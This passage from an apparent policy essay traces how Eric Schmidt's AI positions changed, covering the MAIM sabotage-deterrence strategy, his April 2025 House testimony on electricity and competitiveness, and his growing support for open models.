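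This is a fair reply to people who think MAIM invents the danger, but it is less persuasive to those who would prefer an agreement. MAIM requires a state to know what its rival is training, because otherwise it cannot time its sabotage. If spies and satellites can provide that information, they can also reveal many violations of a treaty, which weakens the common argument that nobody could verify a moratorium. MAIM does have the advantage of needing no formal agreement, so states that distrust each other might reach it when they could not reach a treaty.

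The paper was a change for Schmidt, who had told Congress in 2023 that America needed to win. By the logic of MAIM, an American attempt to win the race to superintelligence would invite an attack on American data centres.

### What Schmidt asked for in 2025

A month later, on 9 April 2025, Schmidt testified to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, as did Wang (Iyer 2025, *Transcript*). Schmidt wrote, "We are in a race, and we must win," but did not mention deterrence by sabotage (Schmidt 2025, *Written Testimony of Dr. Eric Schmidt*).

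| Subject | Schmidt in 2023 | Schmidt in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Not working on Terminator-style AI, "and we are not likely to" | Policymakers "cannot afford to wait" to consider general AI, and humans must stay in control |
| Openly available models | Part of a "proliferation problem" | Government should foster them, while developing safeguards |
| Rules for dangerous models | Thresholds at which to "stop and consider" | "Potential regulation focused on liability in extreme cases" |
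| China | May share America's fears of extreme risk | Talks are necessary on bioterrorism and accidental escalation |
| Main requests | Research money, talent and military adoption | Electricity, a White House technology council and fusion power |

His account of the technology had become much more dramatic since 2021, when the commissioners thought breakthroughs in general AI were decades away. He expected AI to improve fastest in mathematics and programming, where a system can check its own answers without physical experiments. It could then train on those answers and keep improving, "relying only on electricity".

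Most of Schmidt's requests concerned electricity. Companies were discussing data centres that would need up to 10 gigawatts, about the output of ten large nuclear reactors. He asked for a bigger grid, more sources of energy, stronger cybersecurity for power companies, American factories for energy equipment, and support for open AI models. Stronger cybersecurity is a safety measure, since he feared that attackers would use AI against the grid. The rest are competitiveness measures, as is the White House council, which he complained "still does not exist" four years after the commission proposed it.

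After 2023, Schmidt's warnings grew more serious while his requests to Congress focused more on competitiveness. The setting explains some of this. The hearing was about energy, and by 2025 Republicans, many of whom disliked regulation, controlled the White House and both houses of Congress. SCSP had made a similar shift in January, when it asked the new president for minimal regulation. But Schmidt included a section on competition in space, so the hearing's subject did not prevent him from adding a sentence on capability thresholds.

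His clearest shift was toward supporting open models. In 2023 he had warned that attackers could strip the guardrails from a powerful model, and nothing in the 2025 testimony suggests that anyone had solved that problem. But the Chinese company DeepSeek had since released strong open models, and Schmidt feared that America would fall behind if its own systems were "overly closed". When preventing misuse conflicted with keeping up, he accepted more risk of misuse and left the safeguards for later.

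That August, in a New York Times essay with the researcher Selina Xu, Schmidt argued that Silicon Valley had become too fixated on general AI and that America could lose to China by neglecting the AI it already had. This was close to the commission's view in 2021, but five months earlier he had co-written a strategy for superintelligence. A country can prepare for an uncertain danger while also using existing AI, but a legislator following Schmidt's advice would have struggled to tell which to do first.
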